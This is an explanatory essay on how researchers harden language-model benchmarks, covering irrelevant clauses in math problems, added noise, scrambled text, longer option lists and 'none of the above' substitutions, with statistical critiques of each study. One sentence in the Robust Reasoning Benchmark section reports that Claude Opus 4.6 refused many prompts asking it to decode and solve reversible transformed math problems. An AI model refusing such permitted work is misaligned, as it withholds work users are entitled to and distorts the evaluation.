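In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. They marked the names and numbers as variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions such as divisibility to keep the answers whole numbers. A program filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems. The team checked ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved, to catch wrong answer keys. They gave 25 models eight solved examples before each problem and had them write out their reasoning.

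The team also made versions with extra clauses. In some, the solver needs the new clauses to get the answer, such as a phone call that gets cheaper after 25 minutes or a discount on bills above $10. In the set called GSM-NoOp, for "no operation", the new clause looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

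Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows for five of the models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses, both needed | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

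The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is the result for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, so the "65%" is in percentage points. The score fell about three points when the names and numbers were changed, and the other 63 when the irrelevant clause was added.

Added length cannot explain the drops in the strongest models' scores. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, while adding two clauses that were needed to solve the problem made no clear difference.

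Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably lack "genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. They pointed out that most models did no better when given eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. When they instead gave two models eight solved GSM-NoOp problems, whose solutions ignore the irrelevant clause, Llama3-8B scored the same as before and a Phi-3 model scored slightly worse.

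Some of the published scores may be unreliable. The results table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new names and numbers, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Several other pairs of models also match to the last digit, so someone almost certainly copied one model's results into the other's row.

### Do new names and numbers lower scores?

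Most of the statistical criticism of GSM-Symbolic concerns its milder finding, that scores fall when only the names and numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's 50 scores on new sets of problems with its score on the 100 originals, treating the original score as exact. But the originals are only one set of 100 problems. Gemma2-9b's scores on the new sets, for example, have a standard deviation of about three points, so its score on the originals could easily be a few points high by luck. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this criticism in a 2025 article and argued for a test that allows for chance in both the original and new scores.

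In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant on those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a problem should get it right every time, whatever the names. Their example is a pupil who can do all of primary school mathematics and no high school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the pupil scores 50%, but it would be misleading to say that the pupil has an even chance on each question. Gemma2-9b, unlike the pupil, sometimes solved the original version of a problem but failed a version in which only the names were different.

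That is good evidence of inconsistency. But new names can help an inconsistent solver as often as they hurt it, so the argument doesn't show that scores fall on average.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the comparison again with 20 of the 25 models. They left out the four from OpenAI and one that they could not get to run, so all 20 are open-weight models (anyone can download them), with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They analysed each model's answers with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for some templates being harder than others:

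log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂γ + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The term u is the template's own difficulty, and β₁ is the effect of using a new version. γ (gamma) measures how large the numbers in the problem are, by summing the base-10 logarithms of all integers written as digits. The kiwi problem, with 44 and 58, has a γ of about 3.4. The researchers first fitted the formula without γ and then with it. To judge significance, they refitted the formula to 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

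Without γ, the effect of new versions was significant for 8 of the 20 models. Only one false positive would be expected from 20 tests at the 5% level, so the new versions are probably harder for some of the models. The other 12 models' scores may also have fallen slightly. The original score varies by about three points by chance, so the test would usually miss a real fall of three or four points.

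The new versions also contain larger numbers than the originals, which add construct-irrelevant difficulty to a test of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues dismissed number size as an explanation, partly because Gemma2-9b-it still got 98.3% of its equations right, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But such differences add up over a solution. With four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about two of the eight points that this model lost. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to the formula, the effect of new versions stopped being significant for four of the eight models. For these four, the data no longer show a clear drop beyond what larger numbers would cause, though there may still be one.

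The team then tried four other prompts on the eight models. Two had solutions in plain sentences, one of them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two had the model write a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of the four prompts. One would expect some of this by chance, because the team had chosen these eight for their significant drops with the original prompt.

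Of the remaining three models, Microsoft's phi-2 still did worse on new versions when it wrote sentences but not when it wrote programs, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. Google's gemma-2b did worse with plain sentences but not with the three headings, perhaps because listing the quantities first helped it keep track of them. Phi-3.5-mini did worse only with the simpler programs, and that drop was barely significant (p = 0.0495). Długosz and colleagues conclude that it is premature to generalize about whether language models reason.

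They did not retest the irrelevant clauses. Drops of 15 to 63 points are far too large for these statistical objections to explain, so the case against GSM-NoOp has to be based on the content of the clauses.

### Clauses that turn out to matter

Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to write new clauses. In a 2026 replication, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the paper's three published examples as a guide, and 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried the problems. On the full set, the drops in accuracy were about as large as in 2024.

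GPT-5.5 then labelled each of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and rated only 117 (12%) as truly irrelevant. One of these mentions a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller order. Another gives the number of unpaid days someone took off in a month the question doesn't cover. One rejected clause says that three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A solver who accounts for this gets a different total and is arguably right, so the answer key is wrong or at least disputable. On the 117 remaining problems, the three models lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

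This suggests that much of the measured drop came from faulty items, but the filter may also have made the test easier. GPT-5.5 had to judge whether each clause matters, as the solvers do. If language models tend to misread the same clauses, the filter would remove the irrelevant clauses that mislead solvers. Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses, less strictly, and kept 36% of them. The drops vanished on that selection too. But the two auditors often disagreed (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and both are language models. People would have to label the clauses to settle this.

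A newer experiment with human selection did find a drop in accuracy. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three clauses for each template, then picked by hand one that left the answer unchanged and was plausible enough to tempt a solver. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from late 2024, fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, although a neutral sentence with the same numbers alone lowered its accuracy by five points. The smaller Gemma-2-9B fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. Adding a clause that the solver needed lowered the Llama model's accuracy by only about four points.

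Hand-picked irrelevant clauses still mislead some models, mostly ones older or smaller than the Claude models in the replication. The two experiments also used different clauses, so the difference in models or in clauses could explain why only one found a drop.

### From one irrelevant sentence to whole documents

Problems generated from a diagram avoid most disputes about what is relevant. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM-DC, a benchmark built this way. Each point in the diagram is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program finds the path of calculations that leads to the answer, adds quantities that are not on it, and turns everything into sentences. The added statements are irrelevant because no step of the required calculation uses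 them.

The team gave six models problems that required two, three, four or five steps, and varied the number of irrelevant statements from 1 to 15 at each step count. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

These percentages count a solution only if every equation in it is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined. A model that makes a mistake while working out a quantity it didn't need therefore fails, even if its final answer is right. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 = 1, to keep the numbers small. This can't cause the decline, because it is the same at every level of clutter, but it may be one reason the scores are so low to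 begin with.

Yang, Huang and colleagues also report that irrelevant statements reduce accuracy more when the calculation has more steps. They model the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of irrelevant statements. For Grok-3-Beta, they put δ at 0.11 with two steps and 0.49 with five. The second figure doesn't fit their results. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one statement and fifteen, but the reported rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The direction of the effect may be right, but the exponents are too unreliable to predict scores.

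*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added longer material to items from 11 existing benchmarks: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the question. The strongest of the seven models tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Benchmark (Gemini 2.5 Pro, % correct) | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Lookalike text |
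|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBEH-Mini (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| MultihopRAG (answers from several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so its drops amount to one or two problems. The 12-point drop on GPQA with a random document is harder to dismiss, since such a document clearly has no bearing on the question. The largest drops came from lookalike texts, but these drops are difficult to interpret. The researchers filtered out added texts that helped with the answer, but that doesn't rule out texts that support a different answer. If a lookalike document contains a false statement about the topic, the model has to decide which source to trust, and the item tests something other than tolerance for irrelevant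 material.

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* mentions drops of up to 80%. This figure is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and compares harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores. The model's score on one benchmark of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, which caused much of the fall in its harmonic mean. The drop in its ordinary average over the 11 benchmarks is about 45%.

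Stronger models didn't reliably lose a smaller share of their scores. Lookalike texts reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38% and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b's by 30%, although Gemini had the higher average without added text.

### Text that is hard to read

A test builder can also make the existing text harder to read, and typing errors are a mild way to do this. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even when it reasoned step by step. A misspelled word seldom changes what a school math problem means, so most of the answer keys should still be correct. But if a typing error makes a number word or a name unclear, the item may no longer have a single right answer.

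*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, applying 13 transformations to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others write the text back and forth across a grid or alternate the words of two problems. The prompt explains the rule and tells the model to recover the original text before solving the problem. The researchers used a program to confirm that every transformation is exactly reversible, so the answer keys are as accurate as before.

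GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped with the transformations. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the prompts. A scorer that marks refusals wrong will count them as failures of mathematics, although the model never tried the problems. The five open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some transformations. Like the models in the MetaBench-Harness experiment, they had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and some may have failed because they used up those tokens unscrambling the text.

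Golikov and colleagues recognized that decoding was hard to separate from mathematics, so they ran a second experiment with plain text. They gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last, so the earlier problems and the model's own solutions to them acted as irrelevant text. All the open-weight models, including the largest, with 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when it was presented alone.

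### Trick questions and reading load in tests for people

People also make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant information. In a 1984 study, K. Denise Muth found that adding unneeded information to word problems lowered American sixth-graders' accuracy. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble, France, told young pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Of 97 pupils, 76 worked out an age from the two numbers. Those pupils could add, and most surely knew that sheep do not determine a captain's age. A common explanation is that school had taught them to expect every problem to have an answer and every number to be useful.

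Teachers call some such items trick questions, but the term is vague. Roberts (1993), in *AN EMPIRICAL-STUDY ON THE NATURE OF TRICK TEST QUESTIONS*, collected definitions from students and found seven components. The students gave the highest ratings to the item writer's intent to mislead and to the question having more than one correct answer. They did only slightly better than chance at sorting statistics items into trick and ordinary questions, and they were no better at spotting deliberate tricks than accidental ones.

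In automatic hardening, the writer's intention is often stated in the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, instruct a language model to add a condition that seems related to the story but is useless for the solution, without hints such as "but he doesn't buy any". Every resulting item is a trick question by the students' first criterion, but many are not by their second. In one example, Albert buys two large and two small pizzas, and the problem also includes the number of slices in a medium pizza. No sensible reading would count the medium pizza in the total. The second criterion is more useful for a test builder, because an item with two defensible answers is faulty whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

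*The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests* (2001) tested the effect of making text easier instead of harder. Jamal Abedi and Carol Lord simplified the wording of items from the American national mathematics assessment while keeping the mathematics the same, then gave 1,174 eighth-graders a mixture of original and simplified items. Scores on the simplified items were slightly but significantly higher, and pupils in low and average mathematics classes were among those who gained most. Some of the difficulty of the original items must therefore have come from their language. However, simpler wording did not remove the gap between pupils who were still learning English and other pupils.

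The same experiment works on a hardened item. If a model's score recovers when someone simplifies the wording without changing the problem, the wording caused the drop.

### Is ignoring irrelevant text part of reasoning?

Selecting the relevant information is arguably part of the capability being tested, because a solver has to choose premises before drawing a conclusion from them, and outside school nobody marks which ones matter. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as an ability worth testing in its own right. They rewrite competition problems as realistic stories, from which the model has to work out the mathematical problem.

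Some GSM-NoOp errors are clearly errors of reasoning. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies at listed prices, and it includes the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. The word "now" rules out any reasonable reading that gives that answer.

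Qu and Gomes looked for the source of such errors inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 successive layers. They took problems that the model got right with a neutral sentence and wrong with a misleading one, and copied its internal representation of the question from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 it had almost no effect, so the model had already extracted the information it would use from the question. In separate tests, the researchers had identified these layers as the ones where the model selects which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers.

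They also found components in these layers that reduced the model's use of the misleading clause. Doubling the output of those components corrected 51% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen components from other layers. The model's errors seem to come from planning the wrong calculation, not from misreading the sentences or doing the sums incorrectly. Planning is central to solving a word problem, so this supports the view that GSM-NoOp tests reasoning.

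It doesn't settle the question, because a model that reasonably took an ambiguous clause to be relevant would also plan a different calculation. People usually assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, so someone who is told that five kiwis were too small may well suppose that those kiwis don't count. The standard prompt encourages this assumption, since every number in its eight solved examples is needed for the answer. However, Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better after seeing examples in which the solution ignored a clause. These are small models, though, and a stronger one might have learned from the examples to ignore such clauses.

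The best evidence that ignoring irrelevant text is a separate skill from calculating comes from a training experiment with GSM-DC. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on clean problems and another on problems with a lot of irrelevant text. The two scored almost the same on clean problems of up to 15 steps (82.0% and 82.3%), but on cluttered problems the first scored 35.9% and the second 78.0%. A test that combines the two skills would therefore rank the second model far above the first, and its scores would not show that the two calculate equally well when given only the facts they need.

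If a careful reader can show from the text that an added sentence doesn't change the answer, as in Liam's problem, a wrong answer is at least partly a failure of reasoning. If the reader has to guess what the item writer meant, the item is ambiguous and should be removed. Adding long, obviously unrelated text or garbling the wording mainly tests how well the reader tolerates text that is tedious or hard to read.

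GPT-4o got 63% of GSM-NoOp problems right, while a solver that turned every number into an operation would get nearly all of them wrong. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that the models of 2024 did not reason at all. The errors show that GPT-4o's reasoning was unreliable because it sometimes used irrelevant numbers, much as the pupils did when they worked out the captain's age.

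### Deciding whether the text belongs in the test

A test builder can decide whether to add irrelevant text by naming the situation that the score is meant to predict and asking whether such text occurs there, without first settling what reasoning is. By this rule, the recitals in the CombiChem contract belong in a test of contract review, and typing errors belong in a test for a homework assistant. Zhang, Huang and colleagues observe in *GSM-Noise* that real users often send messy and badly formed questions. But hardly anyone will ever send a model a problem written back and forth across a grid, so a low score on such items predicts little about the model's usefulness.

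How often such text occurs matters too. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of plain school problems and 78% of those with a misleading clause. If one in twenty of the problems that users send contains such a clause, the model should solve about 94% of them:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 78% = 94.2%

If half of them do, the figure is 86.5%. A test in which every item has a misleading clause would predict 78% in both cases. A test builder can do better by collecting a sample of real requests and counting how many contain irrelevant or garbled material. The builder can then either use the same proportion in the test or report scores on plain and altered items separately, so that readers can weight them for their own use.

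## Hardening by changing the answer options

A test builder can also change only the answer options. In an ordinary multiple-choice item, a test-taker can work out the answer and look for it among the options, or reject distractors until one option is left. Rejecting distractors often takes less knowledge, and builders who change the options mostly want to make that strategy less effective. Educational researchers studied such changes long before language models existed. In 1989, Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing compiled advice from testing textbooks into a list of item-writing rules, many of which concern the options.

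### From four options to ten

MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten, so a blind guess succeeds about 10% of the time instead of 25%. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options it will score

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

and with ten it will score

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64.

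The six lost points came from lucky guesses, so the lower score is closer to what the model knows. A model that knows 70% of the answers would score 0.775 with four options and 0.73 with ten. The ten-point difference in knowledge thus produces a gap of 7.5 points with four options and 9 points with ten, so the longer list separates the two models slightly better.

This benefit depends on distractors that someone who doesn't know the answer might choose. In 2005 Michael Rodriguez reviewed 80 years of research on tests for people and concluded that three options are usually enough. Item writers seldom write more than two distractors that attract anybody, and an option that nobody would pick doesn't reduce guessing. In the studies he reviewed, going from four options to three made items slightly easier but no worse at separating strong test-takers from weak ones.

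The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors in MMLU-Pro. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used other language models to judge items from MMLU and MMLU-Pro against 19 writing rules taken from education. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one MMLU-Pro item about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the answer key has "zero" and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Models split between the two, and those that pick "does not change" are marked wrong even though it is also correct.

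GPT-4 Turbo's distractors may be no worse individually than those in the original exams. An MMLU-Pro item has nine distractors where an MMLU item has three, so it has more chances to contain a faulty one. If 10% of items with three distractors have a second correct answer, and each distractor is equally likely to be that answer, then 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of items with nine distractors should have one. The same calculation for implausible distractors gives 20%. Both figures are a little above what the audit found. A human who had to write nine distractors per item might have produced as many faulty items.

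The 22% is a rough estimate. When Balepur and colleagues tested 23 models as judges of writing errors, the best one matched human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported an error would have matched them 74% of the time. The estimate may also be too high. If 22% of questions have two correct answers, and a model that knows the subject picks the expected one half the time, it can't score above 89%. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro questions. Either the judges reported too many second answers, or the expected answer is usually recognisable as the better one.

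Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. This 16-point drop has at least three causes: less lucky guessing, more faulty items, and harder questions, since MMLU-Pro also added questions that need more reasoning. The averages don't show how much each contributed. Faulty items can also affect how models rank. Across 12 benchmarks, including MMLU but not MMLU-Pro, Balepur and colleagues removed the items that broke two or more writing rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro then moved from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Builders can't simply ask a language model to repair the faults. When GPT-5.2 was used this way on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it introduced a new fault in 56% of the items.

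### Answering without the question

The best argument for changing the options is that models can often pick the right one without reading the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on part of a benchmark and tested it on the rest, giving it only the options both times. On MMLU it got 39% right, against 25% for blind guessing.

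Adding distractors did not stop the trained model from answering without the question. On MMLU-Pro, it got 41% right from the options alone, slightly more than on MMLU, although blind guessing had fallen to 10%. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned to recognise the six new distractors by their style and was choosing among the original four options. The longer list therefore lowers the score of a test-taker who guesses blindly, but not of one who has seen many machine-written distractors. Without the training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. It is also unclear how often a model uses such cues when it can read the question.

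A model's score when it sees only the answer options can partly reflect its knowledge of the subject. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces and found that the models often guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Working out from four options that a question must be about renewable energy takes some knowledge of renewable energy.

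Other traces did rely on superficial cues. One item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Haladyna and Downing had already advised item writers to avoid this problem by making all the options similar in content. Replacing one option removed the shortcut without making the item harder for someone who knows the answer.

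Eltahir and colleagues have a way to discourage elimination without writing any new distractors. They take several questions about the same passage or topic, put all their options in one list, and ask the model to assign an option to each question, using no option twice. A distractor for one question now competes with distractors and correct answers written for the others. With five four-option questions, blind guessing gets all five right once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. With the pooled list of 20 options, the chance is one in

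20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480.

Pooling hurt weak models far more than strong ones. On MMLU-Pro, with three questions and 30 options in each pool, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 89.8% to 88.6% and Qwen2.5-7B from 42.6% to 25.0%. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the gap between the best and worst of 11 models grew from 25 points to 46. One would expect this if strong models mostly recognise the right answer and weak models mostly eliminate wrong ones. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the pattern could differ if they used such reasoning to compare options.

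A pooled list is also longer, and assigning options to several questions at once is more awkward. To check whether this caused the drop, the researchers kept the list the same length but replaced every distractor with a correct answer to some unrelated question. All 11 models then did at least as well on QuALITY as they had with four ordinary options. The format alone therefore seems to do little harm, although the replacement options were easy to reject, which could have hidden a modest effect. Pooling also carries the same risk as writing more distractors, because an option written for one question may correctly answer another. Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for such cases.

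### Lists of hundreds of options

Very long lists create difficulty unrelated to guessing. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) had models use hospital records to choose a diagnosis from between 5 and 640 options. GPT-5.4 got 98.5% right with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Luck can explain almost none of this drop, because a model that scores 98.5% with five options must know about 98% of the answers, even if it guesses blindly on all the others.

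The researchers also tested whether the length of the text caused the failures, by adding irrelevant text instead of options. Up to 7,520 additional tokens lowered the score of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B by an average of 2.5 points on the diagnoses and less than a point on another task. This control is weaker than it looks, because the added text was a short notice that it contained nothing relevant, repeated many times. A model can ignore that more easily than a list of plausible diseases. The longest control was also only about a tenth as long as a list of 640 options, which comes to about 74,000 tokens at an average of 116 tokens per option. So length may well contribute to the failures on the longest lists.

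With 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B chose one from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points when Lin and colleagues split the 160 options into small groups and had the model pick one from each, then choose among those picks. The model evidently had medical knowledge that it failed to apply to a long list. Those 20 points are construct-irrelevant difficulty in a test of medical knowledge, but they may be part of the construct in a test of assigning billing codes, which requires choosing from thousands of entries. Even then, a hospital could split the list in the same way.

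### "None of the above" as the correct answer

Another way to harden an item is to replace the correct option with "none of the above". A test-taker can no longer recognise the answer and has to reject every other option, which changes the task. Many exam questions call for the best of the available options, which a test-taker can find by comparing them. To choose "none of the above", the test-taker has to decide that even the best remaining option isn't good enough, and the question may not provide a standard for deciding that.

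Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. In one, "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option, "Reassurance". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions remained. Without that check, automatic substitution could have left about a third of the items with wrong answer keys.

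Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's score fell least, from 93% to 84%, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 96% to 79%. Both were trained to reason at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell furthest, from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table don't match on how much each one lost. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's nine-point drop runs from 3 to 19 points.

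Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical content is the same. They conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. People would also fail this test of reasoning. In an experiment by David DiBattista and colleagues, students averaged 61% on ordinary questions and 42% when "none of the above" was correct. That drop of about 20 points is in the middle of the range for the six models. The comparison shows that a drop of this size is compatible with ordinary human reasoning, but not that models and students are equally affected, because the questions were different.

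Those student results appear in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compares earlier research on people with a new experiment on 28 language models. The models averaged 74% on a selection of MMLU questions, 35% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option, and 67% when it replaced a wrong option. The large drop therefore occurred only when "none of the above" was the right answer. That drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematical problem and check whether it is listed, whereas in business ethics it has to judge whether an imperfect option is acceptable.

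Some of the drop probably comes from wrong keys. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. If "a fetus" disappears from the options, "an embryo" is close enough that a reasonable person might choose it. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions with a language model, but people disagreed with it on more than a quarter of a 200-question sample. (The paper also reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82, which can't be right, because that figure can never exceed the raw agreement of 72%.)

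Their training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on only ordinary questions and another on a mix that included "none of the above". Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| MMLU questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5 | 57.7 |
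| "None of the above" is a distractor | 64.1 | 54.7 |

Accuracy on the original questions barely changed, so the two copies know about the same amount. Yet one scores twice as high as the other when "none of the above" is correct. Part of the gain comes from choosing that option more often, since the same copy now also chooses it too often when it is wrong. But the average of the last two rows also rose, from 46.3% to 56.2%, so the model got better at telling when the option applies. The model mostly learned how to handle the format.

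Research on students is divided over whether "none of the above" improves a test. Critics point out that a student can reject every distractor without knowing the right answer, so a medical exam could give credit to a future doctor who doesn't know what to do. This problem, called construct underrepresentation, also applies to models. The rules that Balepur and colleagues used advise against the option altogether. However, one study found that items with and without it separated strong students from weak ones about equally well (discrimination indices of 0.581 and 0.584).

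The discrimination index is the share of the top 27% of test-takers who answer an item correctly minus the share of the bottom 27% who do. For language models, the index rose when "none of the above" became the correct answer, from 0.37 to 0.47 in science and mathematics. This isn't strong evidence that the altered items are better, because making easy items harder tends to raise the index whatever the source of the difficulty. When most models get an item right, the top and bottom groups can't differ much. The altered items may separate models by how readily they reject all the other options.

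Newer results show almost no drop. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, made the same substitution in logic questions from civil-service, law-school and business-school exams. Twelve models scored between 78.5% and 83.0% on the originals. None lost more than 1.9 points, and two did slightly better. Newer models may well have improved, but the type of question probably explains part of the contrast, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and lost nine points on the medical questions while gaining 0.7 on the logic questions. In many logic questions a solver can prove from the text that an option doesn't follow, whereas a treatment can be second best and still defensible. The small differences in the newer study should be read with some caution, because ten of the twelve original scores are exact multiples of half a point. That is unlikely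 to happen by chance with 6,235 questions and suggests rounding or smaller samples.

### Options that refer to other options

Liu and colleagues ran that experiment as a baseline for LogiHard, a more drastic method that turns the options into statements about other options. A simpler version appeared in *MMLU-Pro+* (2024), which added options of the form "Both X and Y are correct." Every model scored lower than on MMLU-Pro and did worst on items where such an option was the answer.

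LogiHard starts from an item with one correct option out of four. It moves the four options into the question as statements I to IV, marks the correct one as true and the other three as false, and generates new options by rule. An easy item has options such as "only III". Harder ones add "III or I", then "not II", then "neither I nor II". The program works out which of the new options are true and shuffles them all. The new item is usually multi-select, so it may have several correct options, and an answer is right only if it includes exactly those.

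One of the published examples concerns a promotion. Either Zhang or Yan will get the job. If Zhang gets it, the company's overseas project will suffer, and if Yan gets it, the domestic project will be paused. The four original options became these statements:

- I: Perhaps the overseas project won't suffer and the domestic one won't be paused.
- II: If the overseas project suffers, Zhang got the job.
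- III: The overseas project will suffer or the domestic one will be paused.
- IV: If both things happen, both candidates got the job.

Only III follows from the text. (The published example gives the wording of III only indirectly, through a model's reasoning.) The new options, with III marked true and the others false, are as follows.

| New option | Calculation | In the answer key |
|---|---|---|
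| A. I or II | false or false = false | no |
| B. Not IV | not false = true | yes |
| C. Only II | II is false, so false | no |
| D. Not II | not false = true | yes |
| E. None of the statements | III is true, so false | no |

Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the statements and correctly answered B and D.

Liu and colleagues hardened 539 exam questions in this way, and the 12 models they tested scored between 5.0% (Qwen3.6-plus) and 38.3% (GLM-5). The same models scored between 52% and 74% on difficult questions left in their original form. Thirty graduate-level volunteers averaged 79.5% on hardened questions, only 4.5 points below their score on the original versions.

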